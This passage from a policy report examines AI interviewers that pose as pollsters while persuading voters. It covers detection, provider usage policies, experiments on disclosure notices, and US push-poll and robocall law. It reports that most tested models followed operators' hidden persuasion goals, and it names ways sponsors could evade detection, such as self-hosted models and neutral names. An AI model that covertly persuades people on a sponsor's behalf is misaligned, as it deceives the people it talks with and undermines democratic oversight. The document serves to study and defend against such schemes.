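Investigators would learn more from decoy phone lines that can hold a conversation. Altwlkany and colleagues describe Lenny, an older bot that used recorded phrases to keep unwanted callers talking for tens of minutes. Callers clearly recognised it as a bot in only 5% of calls. An AI system with a scripted opinion could do this better, and would make each decoy line a test respondent. The decoys would still miss campaigns that call only registered voters, unless real voters volunteered their numbers.

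### Complaints and text-sender registration

A regulator can easily search complaints for mentions of a poll or survey and check whether those complaints share a phone number, a district or a date. Altwlkany and colleagues report that the American Do Not Call registry received more than 2.6 million complaints in 2025, 61% of them about robocalls.

But people rarely complain about persuasion they have not noticed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, only 14.6% of shoppers reported bias when the chatbot was instructed to hide its promotion, compared with 22.3% when it promoted products without hiding it. If the same share of respondents noticed a disguised interview, 10,000 interviews would leave about 1,460 people suspicious, and if one in a hundred of them complained, the regulator would receive about 15 complaints. Those complaints could still be useful, since 68% of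 the products that suspicious shoppers named in the hidden version were sponsored.

Some people sense that an AI is pushing them but can't say how. When Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried out software that labels an AI's manipulative tactics, one of their 12 volunteers said the AI seemed to be "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A complaint form should therefore include concrete questions, such as whether the interviewer disagreed with an answer, what it said about the candidates and whether it asked the same question again.

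Text messages leave a different record, because American phone companies require bulk senders to register. According to Bandwidth's *Campaign Verify tokens for political messaging*, political organisations have needed a token since 17 February 2026 to send bulk texts through any of the three main channels. To get one, an organisation pays $95 to Campaign Verify, a nonprofit that checks its identity against election filings. Phone companies may block or fine organisations that send texts without a token.

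The rule covers "527" organisations, named after the section of the tax code for candidates, parties and political committees. It does not cover companies, charities or supposed research firms. The check also relies partly on what senders say about themselves. *30826*, a help page from Twilio, which sends texts for businesses, describes a rejection when a 527 organisation selects the political category but supplies no token. A sponsor that registered as a market researcher might never be asked for one. Its registration would still be useful later as a written, possibly false statement of who was sending the messages and why. Phone calls and web surveys don't require a token.

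### What AI companies can see and forbid

The company that runs the model may have the best evidence. When an AI interviewer uses a commercial model, a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic processes the instruction to persuade and the whole conversation. An outside investigator would have to demand these records, and the provider may not have kept them.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids disguised political interviews, because it bans automated campaign outreach and public-facing campaign chatbots that interact with voters, whoever operates them. It also bans using OpenAI's services to decide which voter should receive which message. Campaigns may still have the services summarise polling and survey results for internal use. A sponsor could therefore describe a disguised interview as permitted research, and a reviewer would have to read the model's instructions or conversations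 to find out otherwise.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to developers, to customers who reach its Claude models through cloud companies, and to the users of products built on Claude. In 2024 the policy prohibited promoting candidates and soliciting votes. That year, Anthropic said it audited how developers used its models, worked with Amazon and Google to find election abuses on their cloud services, and suspended accounts in extreme cases. Using a usage-analysis tool, Anthropic found that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use in 2024, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the American election. A provider can therefore monitor a subject across all its customers, but these figures do not measure how many disguised interviews it would catch. A search for election topics would miss a campaign about a zoning measure that never mentioned a vote.

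Providers can also make their models harder to misuse. Of the 15 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, 14 followed the operator's hidden goal, often in more than half of replies. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions. The goals in that experiment were commercial and went against the model's own advice, so GPT-6.1-sol might comply more often if told to argue for a candidate. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. An investigator could then compare a survey's declared purpose with its transcripts, though a dishonest operator could register a false purpose.

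None of this works against a sponsor that runs a freely available model on its own computers. The model's provider has no logs and no account to suspend, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that even a small model can be trained to persuade well. NPR reports that Akillion, a campaign supplier whose clients include many candidates, already lets people run their own language models instead of using the big companies' services. The instructions and transcripts may then exist only on computers that the sponsor or its supplier controls, and an investigator would need legal power to obtain them.

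## Deciding what respondents must be told, and whether telling them works

Detecting a disguised interview takes time and often requires records that only the sponsor has. A simpler safeguard is to make the interviewer tell respondents that it is an AI (AI disclosure), who is paying for the interview (sponsor disclosure), or that it aims to persuade them (intent disclosure). In experiments, AI disclosure alone has had little effect on persuasion, while intent disclosure has cut it by about half in some settings. The evidence on sponsor disclosure is older and less direct.

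### How people react to an interested sponsor

The case for disclosure depends on persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about how others try to persuade them. The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea in 1994 and argued that people acquire this knowledge over time. For example, a salesperson's question about your family seems friendly until you recognise it as a sales technique and start to resist.

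Williams and colleagues ran four experiments with undergraduate marketing students to test whether this also happens with survey questions. In the first, they asked students how likely they were either to floss or to eat fatty foods in the next week. Some saw only the question, while others also saw a sponsor's name below it. The sponsor was either a fairly neutral body, such as the American Dental Association, or an invented group with an obvious interest, such as the Association of Dental Products Manufacturers. Students who answered about one behaviour served as the control group for the other. A week later, 205 of the 232 students reported what they had done.

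| Question about the behaviour | Flossing, times in the week | Fatty foods, times in the week |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| Plain question | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Question from a neutral body | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Question from an interested group | 1.75 | 3.74 |

The plain question seems to have increased flossing and more than halved the eating of fatty foods. When the question came from an interested group, the effect on fatty foods mostly disappeared and the effect on flossing reversed. The group's visible motive gave students a reason to resist, while a neutral body's respectable name gave them little. Other students used a seven-point scale to rate how far each version seemed intended to persuade them. The plain question scored 2.4, the neutral body's question 3.2 and the interested group's 5.9.

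Students also had to be paying attention to resist the question's influence. In the second experiment, some had to count their blinks while they read and answered the question. When the interested group asked about flossing, students who could concentrate flossed 1.92 times, compared with 2.66 in the control group. The blink counters flossed 4.94 times, almost as often as students who had answered the plain question. In a small separate test, distracted students remembered the sponsor's name about as well as the others, so they had probably read it without thinking about the motive. Someone cooking dinner during a telephone interview might likewise hear the sponsor's name without considering why it was asking.

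The third experiment recorded real behaviour by having students choose between rice cakes and chocolate chip cookies in what they thought was a taste test. Among students not counting blinks, 82.6% of the control group chose cookies, compared with 37.0% of those asked a plain question about fatty foods and 78.3% of those asked the same question by an organic food growers' group.

The fourth experiment comes closest to testing intent disclosure. Some of its 108 students first read a summary of research showing that questions about people's intentions can change their behaviour. All of them then read about Teach for America, a programme that recruits graduates as teachers. Among students who were not asked about joining, 11.4% requested more information. Among those who were asked, 34.2% did so if they had not read the summary, compared with 13.2% if they had.

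These results are tentative because the participants were all students, the first two experiments relied on self-reports, and the groups were small. In the fourth experiment, 34.2% and 13.2% correspond to 12 people and 5 people. The control group reported flossing 6.41 times in the first experiment and 2.66 times in the second, a gap larger than the effect of the plain question in either. The preregistered trials of the question-behaviour effect found no effect, so the interested sponsor may have cancelled a smaller effect than these experiments suggest.

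The experiments date from 2004, long before automated interviewers could argue back. But awareness also weakened the influence of hypothetical questions in the studies by Moore and colleagues, and newer chatbot experiments suggest that knowing about a motive helps people resist.

### Why an AI label does little

In a text chat, an AI label gives most people no new information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a model that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another was told that the chatbot was an AI, on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The study ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered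 it, but at least 98% of people in every group recognised the chatbot as an AI.

An AI label does not seem to matter much more when people are unsure who wrote a message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies. The argument was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it. The arguments moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0).

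The same seems to be true of conversations. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Both groups actually talked to a model that argued against a doubtful belief they held, and there was no significant difference in how far it persuaded them. The test was imperfect, because only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human afterwards.

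Earlier studies disagree more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, cites experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive, or their source less competent, after learning that an AI had written them. But in one of those studies, people thought less of the source and were still just as willing to use its advice, so a low rating does not always mean less influence. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that the chatbots succeeded despite people perceiving them as AI, so being seen as AI may reduce their influence slightly.

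Telephone calls could be different, because a good synthetic voice can fool people for several minutes. Disclosing that the caller is an AI would then tell people something they didn't know, and they might hang up. That is a good reason to require disclosure, as the European Union's AI Act now does for chatbots, but disclosure probably would not make the people who stay on the line much harder to persuade.

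### What happens when people learn the aim

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label and a fuller notice. The notice included the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. These participants found the conversation more manipulative and argued with the chatbot more in their heads. They did not cut the conversation short, and wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice.

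Because participants received all this information together, the experiment can't show which part had the effect. All three groups knew that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy", but without further disclosure it still moved opinion by more than 12 points, so people can evidently be persuaded even when they know a campaign is involved. Respondents in a disguised interview wouldn't know about the campaign, so honestly disclosing the intent to persuade might have a larger effect on them. Nobody appears to have tested this.

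A more general warning can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before the chat, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

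In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take. This specific warning reduced persuasion by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, which is not a detectable difference. Both estimates had wide margins of error, so a moderate difference is still possible. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, which should reassure research firms that use AI honestly.

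Respondents may therefore need a reason to suspect a motive more than they need the details. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. People who first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed changed their minds 23% less than the control group, or 28% less when the notice also linked OpenAI's chief executive to that party. A notice about unspecified biases that AI companies try to correct had significantly less effect. That notice described accidental bias, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general warning described deliberate persuasion.

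This is the closest recent evidence on sponsor disclosure, since people learned which side the source might favor. But it covers only sources that people expect to disagree with. A respondent who likes the sponsor may trust the interviewer more after learning who the sponsor is.

### Where warnings have failed

In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, researchers told one group beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people who had no warning, a difference that could be due to chance. In two experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their opinions moved toward that side, and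 warning them about the bias did not reduce the effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar result for a chatbot that takes the user's side in personal disputes.

| Experiment | What people learned | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | None detected |
| Boissin and colleagues | Their partner was an AI, not an "expert" | None detected |
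| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot was an AI | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It had instructions to change their opinion | About half as much |
| Orchinik and Rand | People can prompt an AI to persuade | About half as much |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI was biased against their party | 23% to 28% less |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | The chatbot would promote some books | No significant reduction |
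| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* | The assistant was biased | No reduction |

The shoppers may have ignored the warning because they wanted a recommendation and had no opinion to defend, and a sponsored book can still be good. The writing assistant is more worrying for interviews because its suggestions influenced people more when they wrote with them than when they only read them, partly because people put the biased views into their own text. An interviewer could have a similar effect by asking respondents to explain why a claim might be true.

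Halving is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much disclosing the intent to persuade reduces the effect of an AI that argues openly by text, but it may be too optimistic for an AI that persuades through questions. If the effect were also halved for a disguised AI interview, disclosure would lower the worst-case estimate from ten points to about five.

### When and how to give the notice

All the notices that worked came before the conversation. Telling people afterwards that the writing assistant was biased did not undo its influence. When the shoppers learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points in each persuasion group. Naming the client at the end is acceptable in an honest poll, which should not have persuaded anybody, but it can't reverse the effect of ten minutes of argument.

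Disclosure on request helps only people who are already suspicious. In the shopping experiment, few people noticed any bias when the chatbot hid its aim, so few would have known to ask. Requiring the interviewer to answer such questions truthfully still helps investigators, because a recorded false answer is strong evidence of deception.

People can also miss a notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their notice on the screen for at least ten seconds, which is impossible on the telephone. In the small test by Williams and colleagues, only 29% of undistracted students could write down the sponsor's exact name just after answering its question, though 86% could pick it from a list. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that when the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) tested an AI disclaimer on a mock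 campaign advertisement, many viewers did not notice it in small type.

An AI telephone interviewer should therefore give the notice in one or two short sentences, then stop and ask whether the person wants to continue. If it is going to argue for something, it should repeat the notice just before it starts.

Sponsors can easily evade disclosure by using a neutral-sounding name. The interested groups in 2004 provoked resistance because their names revealed what they sold. Respondents would learn nothing from the name of the "Voter Opinion Center" that texted voters in Alabama, even if it were a properly registered organisation. A useful rule would require sponsors to disclose both their registered name and their position on the issue.

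Operators can also lie about their aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose relies on the operator's own account, and argue that such statements should be binding and open to audit. Before a research firm promises that its interviewer will not try to change anyone's mind, it should test the interviewer for slant.

### What disclosure costs, and what voters accept

Honest researchers may lose some respondents by disclosing that they use AI, but nobody knows how many. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* describes the evidence on response rates as unclear and cites a study suggesting that people are less patient with pauses when they know an AI is causing them. Some respondents hung up early in the trial by Leybzon and colleagues, but every introduction identified the AI, so the trial can't show whether disclosure was the reason. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant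 increase in dropouts, but their participants were paid to stay, unlike strangers who receive a call.

In the AAPC Foundation's test, the disclaimer made viewers more sceptical even of a version of the advertisement that contained no AI-generated material, and people less familiar with technology reacted more strongly. An AI label on a telephone survey might similarly drive away some groups more than others, and so bias the sample, without making those who remain much harder to persuade.

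The foundation also surveyed 1,568 likely voters before the 2026 midterm elections and found that disclosure makes few uses of AI acceptable (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*). Of those surveyed, 84% objected to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice, and 80% still objected if the campaign disclosed it. For a fabricated video of an opponent, the figures were 95% and 93%. Even AI-written fundraising messages drew objections from 51% without disclosure and 46% with it.

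Of these uses, the imitation of a candidate's voice is probably the closest to an interview, because voters hear an artificial speaker. Julie Sweet of the AAPC said that concern grows as the technology becomes more useful for deception. By that standard, a disguised interview would be among the least acceptable uses.

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) describes a poll of 1,000 American adults in which 73.7% wanted campaigns always to disclose AI-written messages. But 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for its materials. That figure may exaggerate the actual loss of support, because people are poor judges of how a fact would change their vote, but it still gives campaigns a motive not to disclose. NPR quotes Josh Justice, whose company Peerly runs a more traditional texting service, as saying that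 a disclaimer makes AI texting "a lot better" but defeats its purpose.

Political consultants would benefit from weaker disclaimer rules, which is a reason to read the AAPC's conclusions with some care. However, a 2024 New York University experiment, reported in Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, also found that viewers reacted badly to AI disclaimers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing intent, unlike labeling the AI, made people judge a campaign's methods more harshly and support stronger penalties against it. This backlash falls on those who persuade, whereas an AI label can hurt anyone who uses the technology.

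### Three notices compared

Suppose an invented group called Build Our Town wants voters to approve a zoning measure and pays for AI telephone interviews about it. The interviewer could open with any of these notices.

| Notice | What respondents learn | Likely effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| "I am an AI interviewer. I would like to ask about the zoning measure." | It is an AI | Little or none |
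| "I am an AI interviewer. Build Our Town, which wants the zoning measure to pass, is paying for this survey." | It is an AI, and who is paying | Some reduction, size unknown |
| "I am an AI working for Build Our Town. My instructions are to persuade you to support the zoning measure." | It is an AI, who is paying, and the aim | Perhaps a reduction of half |

Each notice takes six to eight seconds to say at an ordinary pace, so a sponsor can't reasonably object that the fuller ones are too long.

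The first notice would be true of both an honest survey and a disguised campaign, so it does not help respondents tell them apart.

The second suits a message test, in which respondents will hear one-sided claims and should know who wants them to believe those claims. In an ordinary poll it could distort the results, because some people would answer according to what they think of Build Our Town.

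The third statement would be false in an honest survey, and an AI that reads it aloud can no longer pass as a pollster. A dishonest sponsor would leave it out. But if the law required it, a regulator could prove the violation by comparing the opening of the call with the AI's written instructions, without having to show that anyone changed their mind.

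## Applying laws on polls and automated calls

New Hampshire has required push pollers to state their purpose since 1998, and federal law restricts calls made with artificial voices. To see how far these rules cover a disguised AI interview, suppose a sponsor uses an AI voice to call 200,000 mobile phones in New Hampshire three weeks before an election for governor. The recipients have not agreed to the calls. The voice offers an "issue survey" about taxes, asks a few neutral questions, and then argues against one of the candidates with anyone who stays on the line.

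If one in five people answered, the AI would speak to 40,000. At the rates in Leybzon and colleagues' trial, more than 16,000 would hang up during the introduction and about 17,000 would finish the interview. A two-point effect on those who finished, the top of the likely range so late in a general election, would gain the sponsor's candidate about 340 votes.

### New Hampshire's push-poll law

The state's campaign finance chapter, New Hampshire General Court's *Political Expenditures and Contributions*, sets four conditions for push-polling, and a campaign has to meet all of them:

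- It communicates with voters for or against a candidate or ballot measure, by any means, including phone, text and the internet.
- It asks questions that convey information about an opposing candidate's character, status, or political stance or record.
- Voters are likely to take it for an independent survey, and it includes more than a set number of connected communications lasting less than two minutes. The number is 2,000 in elections for governor, president or Congress, 500 in state senate and local elections, and 200 in state House elections.
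- Its purpose is something other than genuine research.

New Hampshire law allows push-polling if, before asking about a candidate, the caller says that the call is a "paid political advertisement", names the organisations making it and paying for it, gives a working phone number, and names the candidate it supports or opposes. This in effect requires callers to disclose both sponsor and intent. A similar notice halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

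The imagined campaign attacks a candidate while posing as a survey, so it is not research under the state's definition, which rules out any attempt to influence a participant's attitudes or behaviour. But the 17,000 long conversations, where most of the persuasion happens, don't count toward the 2,000-call threshold. The campaign might exceed it only because so many people hang up early. Its lawyers could argue that a call that ended before any question about a candidate is not part of the same series, and no court appears to have settled the point.

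If the interview argued about a ballot measure and never mentioned a candidate, the law would not apply. Legislators have added ballot measures to one part of the definition, but the part about questions still covers only opposing candidates. This gap is serious because a disguised AI interview could have a larger effect on a ballot measure vote than on a general election late in the campaign. The required statement also refers to a "telephone call", although the definition now includes texts and online contact.

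According to the Insights Association's *New Hampshire Push Poll Law*, a violation is a misdemeanour for an individual and a felony for an organisation, with a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. If every answered call were a violation, the imagined campaign could owe $40 million, though actual settlements have been much smaller.

### The New Hampshire cases

In July 2010 a firm called Mountain West contacted 529 households in three days for Paul Hodes, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, and left out the required statement. The firm was fined $20,000, and Research Live's *Mountain West Research Centre fined $20,000 over push polling* reports that it stopped as soon as it learned that people had raised questions. OnMessage, a Republican firm, denied wrongdoing but paid $15,000 over a script used in 400 calls that September for Frank Guinta's congressional campaign, according to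 Legal Newsline's *Settlement reached in New Hampshire's push poll case*. Both settlements come to about $38 per household or call. At that rate, the imagined campaign would owe $1.5 million.

In both cases the state collected money from a contractor, not from the candidate who stood to gain. The attorney general sued the campaign of former congressman Charlie Bass, but in 2014 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that federal campaign finance law overrode the state statute in that case. The statute still lists federal elections, but an official can rely on it more safely in state and local ones.

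Pollsters complained that the state was punishing honest research. CommonWealth Beacon's *New Hampshire push poll law gets it wrong* argued that the law confused push polls with message tests and exposed pollsters to fines of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Campaigns & Elections' *New Hampshire crackdown could cost polling firms* reported that some consultants had become anxious about working in the state at all. The pollsters' complaint is partly justified, since 400 to 529 calls is about the size of a normal message test. But the firms could have avoided the penalties by reading the statement to respondents. A pollster would object that nobody can measure opinion properly after telling respondents that they are hearing an advertisement.

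The legislature sided with the pollsters. The New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the definition of push-polling* (2014) rewrote the part of the definition that now contains the two-minute limit. It also added a definition of genuine research that the industry helped write, according to the Insights Association's *New Hampshire Safe for Real Research as Governor Signs Push Poll Fix*. The current law explicitly protects message testing on randomly selected people, and neither the Mountain West nor the OnMessage calls would reach the law's minimum of 2,000 calls. These changes help researchers, but they left the law focused on short calls just before AI made longer calls cheap.

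### Other states and the free-speech argument

Maine, Nevada, Idaho, Louisiana and West Virginia also have laws on push polls or "persuasive polls". Nevada's definition covers canvassing that is designed to spread negative information about a candidate and does not use scientific sampling to choose whom to contact. The length of the calls does not matter. A ten-minute AI interview with everyone on a voter list would fit that definition much better than New Hampshire's, though one about a ballot measure would again not be covered.

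Critics of such laws argue that they force political speakers to label their speech in the state's words. A caller who has to open with "paid political advertisement" may lose the listener at once, and a small group may decide not to call. AAPC (2024), which represents political consultants, made a similar case against an FCC proposal to require AI disclaimers. It wrote that disclaimers would take up valuable time at the start of calls, and that the cost of compliance might force campaigns to give up AI. Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, objected that the proposal threatened free expression and exceeded the FCC's authority. Push-poll laws also single out questions about candidates, and American courts are suspicious of rules that depend on a speaker's subject.

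Defenders can answer that these laws require disclosure but do not forbid any argument, so a sponsor that names itself may make the same accusation to the same voters. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement that political advertisements name their sponsor.

The defence is convincing for a disguised AI interview, where the sponsor has misled people about the kind of conversation they are having, but less so when a definition is so broad that an honest pollster cannot tell whether it applies. Pollsters said this of New Hampshire's definition before 2014. The Bass case was decided on federal election law, so it did not settle the constitutional question.

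### Consent to calls from an AI voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 largely avoids the problem of telling research from persuasion, because its consent rule for mobile phones applies whether or not the caller is selling something. Callers need prior express consent to use an artificial or prerecorded voice in a call to a mobile phone, except in emergencies or where the FCC has made an exemption. The National Consumer Law Center argued in comments to the FCC that the Act clearly covers calls that are not telemarketing (NCLC, 2025), and the Act's wording supports that reading.

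The FCC confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (February 2024) that AI voices count as artificial. The imagined campaign would therefore break the law whenever its AI spoke to someone who had not agreed to the call. An investigator would only need to show that the voice was artificial, the phone was a mobile and the sponsor had no consent. That is far easier than proving from hundreds of transcripts that the interviewer was trying to persuade people.

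The rule's simplicity also makes it hard on honest researchers. A university that wants to call a random sample of mobile phones with a neutral AI interviewer needs consent just as the sponsor does, and people who have agreed in advance to such calls may differ from everyone else.

Recipients can also sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. For 40,000 answered calls, that would be $20 million to $60 million, a very high price for 340 votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, so a sponsor might argue that a generated voice is not "artificial". The ordinary meaning of the word would make that argument difficult to win.

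FCC rules also require every artificial-voice call to begin by naming whoever is responsible for it. The sponsor could technically comply by setting up a company with a neutral name, so the rule is a weaker protection than the statement New Hampshire requires.

### The cloned Biden calls

The best-known enforcement case shows how slowly penalties arrive. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who knew nothing about the calls. The FCC traced how they were sent in its case against the phone company Lingo Telecom. Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, had hired a company called Voice Broadcasting, which used another company, Life Corp., to send the calls through Lingo.

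New Hampshire's attorney general publicly identified Life Corp. about two weeks after the primary. Fortune (2024) reported in May that Kramer faced a proposed $6 million fine and more than two dozen criminal charges. The FCC finalised the fine in September, eight months after the calls, and Lingo settled for $1 million. A jury later acquitted Kramer of the voter suppression charges.

The FCC fined Kramer for falsifying the caller ID, not for breaking the rule about AI voices. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for AI-based deepfake robocalls* (2024), the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of violating the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A firm that displayed its real number while conducting a disguised AI interview would not commit the caller ID offence, so the case is a weaker precedent than its publicity suggests.

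A better precedent is that of Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, who in 2020 sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in largely Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest or debt collection. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the two men were fined about $5.1 million under the Act. The FCC imposed the fine in 2023, three years after the calls.

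Regulators can stop calls sooner than they can punish anyone, because the FCC can warn a phone company to stop carrying illegal traffic and let other companies block the traffic if the company doesn't comply. In the imagined campaign, three weeks might be enough to stop the calls if a voter complained on the first day. If the sponsor waited until the last weekend to call, even the two weeks it took to identify Life Corp. would be too long.

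### The Club for Growth petition

On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that planned to spend $175 million on the midterm elections, asked the FCC to drop the consent requirement for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones, including calls with AI voices. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) shows that the change would apply to political callers generally, not only to the group.

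The group objects to the word "robocall" and describes a system in which a person starts the call and an AI agent then conducts an interview (Shepardson, 2026, *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*). It also argues that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. The group doesn't propose disguising calls in these statements, but the exemption would cover disguised AI interviews as well as honest polls and open appeals for votes.

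*Political AI robocalls without consent* (The Dispute Index, 2026) summarises the conditions accepted in the petition. A caller could ring the same line no more than three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list. These conditions would limit annoyance but do little about deception, because one ten-minute conversation may be enough to persuade someone, and a person who believes the call is a survey has no special reason to opt out.

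Many of the objections concern cloned voices and the number of calls. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned of deepfakes that mimic recognisable people. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, told Swenson to expect "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". A disguised AI interview needs no cloned voice, so Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice raised a more relevant concern when she warned that an AI could manipulate voters in conversation with inaccurate or incomplete information. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that voters might not know how the AI was capturing or reusing their data.

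The Club for Growth reasonably complains that the FCC's rules are inconsistent. The FCC already lets companies send automated messages about package deliveries to mobiles without consent, and it lets political groups make automated calls to landlines. Exempting only genuine research would be a safer way to help honest pollsters, but it could be unconstitutional. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exemption for calls collecting government debts because it favoured one subject over others. The court left in place the consent rule for political calls, which the consultants had hoped to overturn.

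The FCC took comments until 19 October. The next day, EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported that a spokesperson had told Al Jazeera the agency had no plans to move the petition toward an order. On 30 October, EPIC, a privacy organisation, was still urging the FCC to deny the petition. No decision had been reported by early December, so callers still need consent.

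### Texts, landlines and calls that a human starts

The imagined campaign would face different rules if it changed how it reached people.

| Method | Is consent needed? |
|---|---|
| AI voice to a mobile phone | Yes |
| AI voice to a home landline | No, if the call is noncommercial and meets the FCC's conditions |
| AI text messages to a voter list | Usually not |
| Human dials a mobile, then an AI voice takes over | Very probably |
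| Human dials a mobile by hand and does the interview | No |

The FCC exempted noncommercial calls to home landlines in 1992, and later added the conditions that the Club for Growth now proposes for mobiles. Consumer Federation of America (2025) criticised the FCC for considering the removal of one of these conditions, the automatic opt-out, which is among the few ways people can stop calls without help from a court or regulator.

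Text messages have no voice, so the artificial-voice rule does not apply to them. The Act does cover texts sent with an automatic dialling system, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that such a system must use a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts people from a voter list usually falls outside that definition. The chatbots that texted voters in 2026 could therefore contact people who had never agreed to hear from them.

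Many political texting systems also have a person press a button to send each message. In May 2026 Joe Shields petitioned the FCC to treat such a system as an automatic dialler if the person's only role is to click "send" on thousands of texts an hour. The FCC's notice attributes that description to Shields's petition, although Shepardson's report applies it to the Club for Growth's system. Granting Shields's petition would matter more for AI texting than granting the Club for Growth's request.

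The Act restricts artificial voices as well as automatic diallers, so having a human dial is not enough to make an AI voice call lawful. The FCC has also said that its rules apply when a live agent uses an AI voice to appear to speak, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024). A caller is in a better legal position if they speak in their own voice, explain that an AI will conduct the interview, and transfer only people who agree. But if the caller described persuasion as research, a court might not treat that agreement as consent, because the person agreed to something else.

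New Hampshire has a separate rule for prerecorded political messages. Legal Newsline's *N.H. Dems paying $5K over prerecorded message* reports that the state's Democratic Party agreed to pay $5,000 under that rule. An AI interviewer composes its speech during the call, so its words may not count as prerecorded.

### The cruise company that posed as a pollster

In March 2015, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and ten state attorneys general announced the largest known American case of sugging by telephone, against Caribbean Cruise Line and several other companies. Recorded calls invited people to take a short political survey and offered them a cruise to the Bahamas in return. Anyone who pressed a key to claim the cruise reached a salesperson. The FTC said the campaign averaged 12 to 15 million calls a day from October 2011 to July 2012, or roughly four billion in all.

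Genuine political surveys are exempt from the FTC's telemarketing rule because they sell nothing. The companies lost that exemption once the survey led to a sales pitch, whatever the questions were about. Caribbean Cruise Line agreed to a penalty of $7.73 million, but the FTC suspended most of it once the company paid $500,000. The company therefore paid about one dollar for every 8,000 calls, which is too little to deter a profitable campaign. A class action under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act led to a much larger settlement of between $56 million and $76 million.

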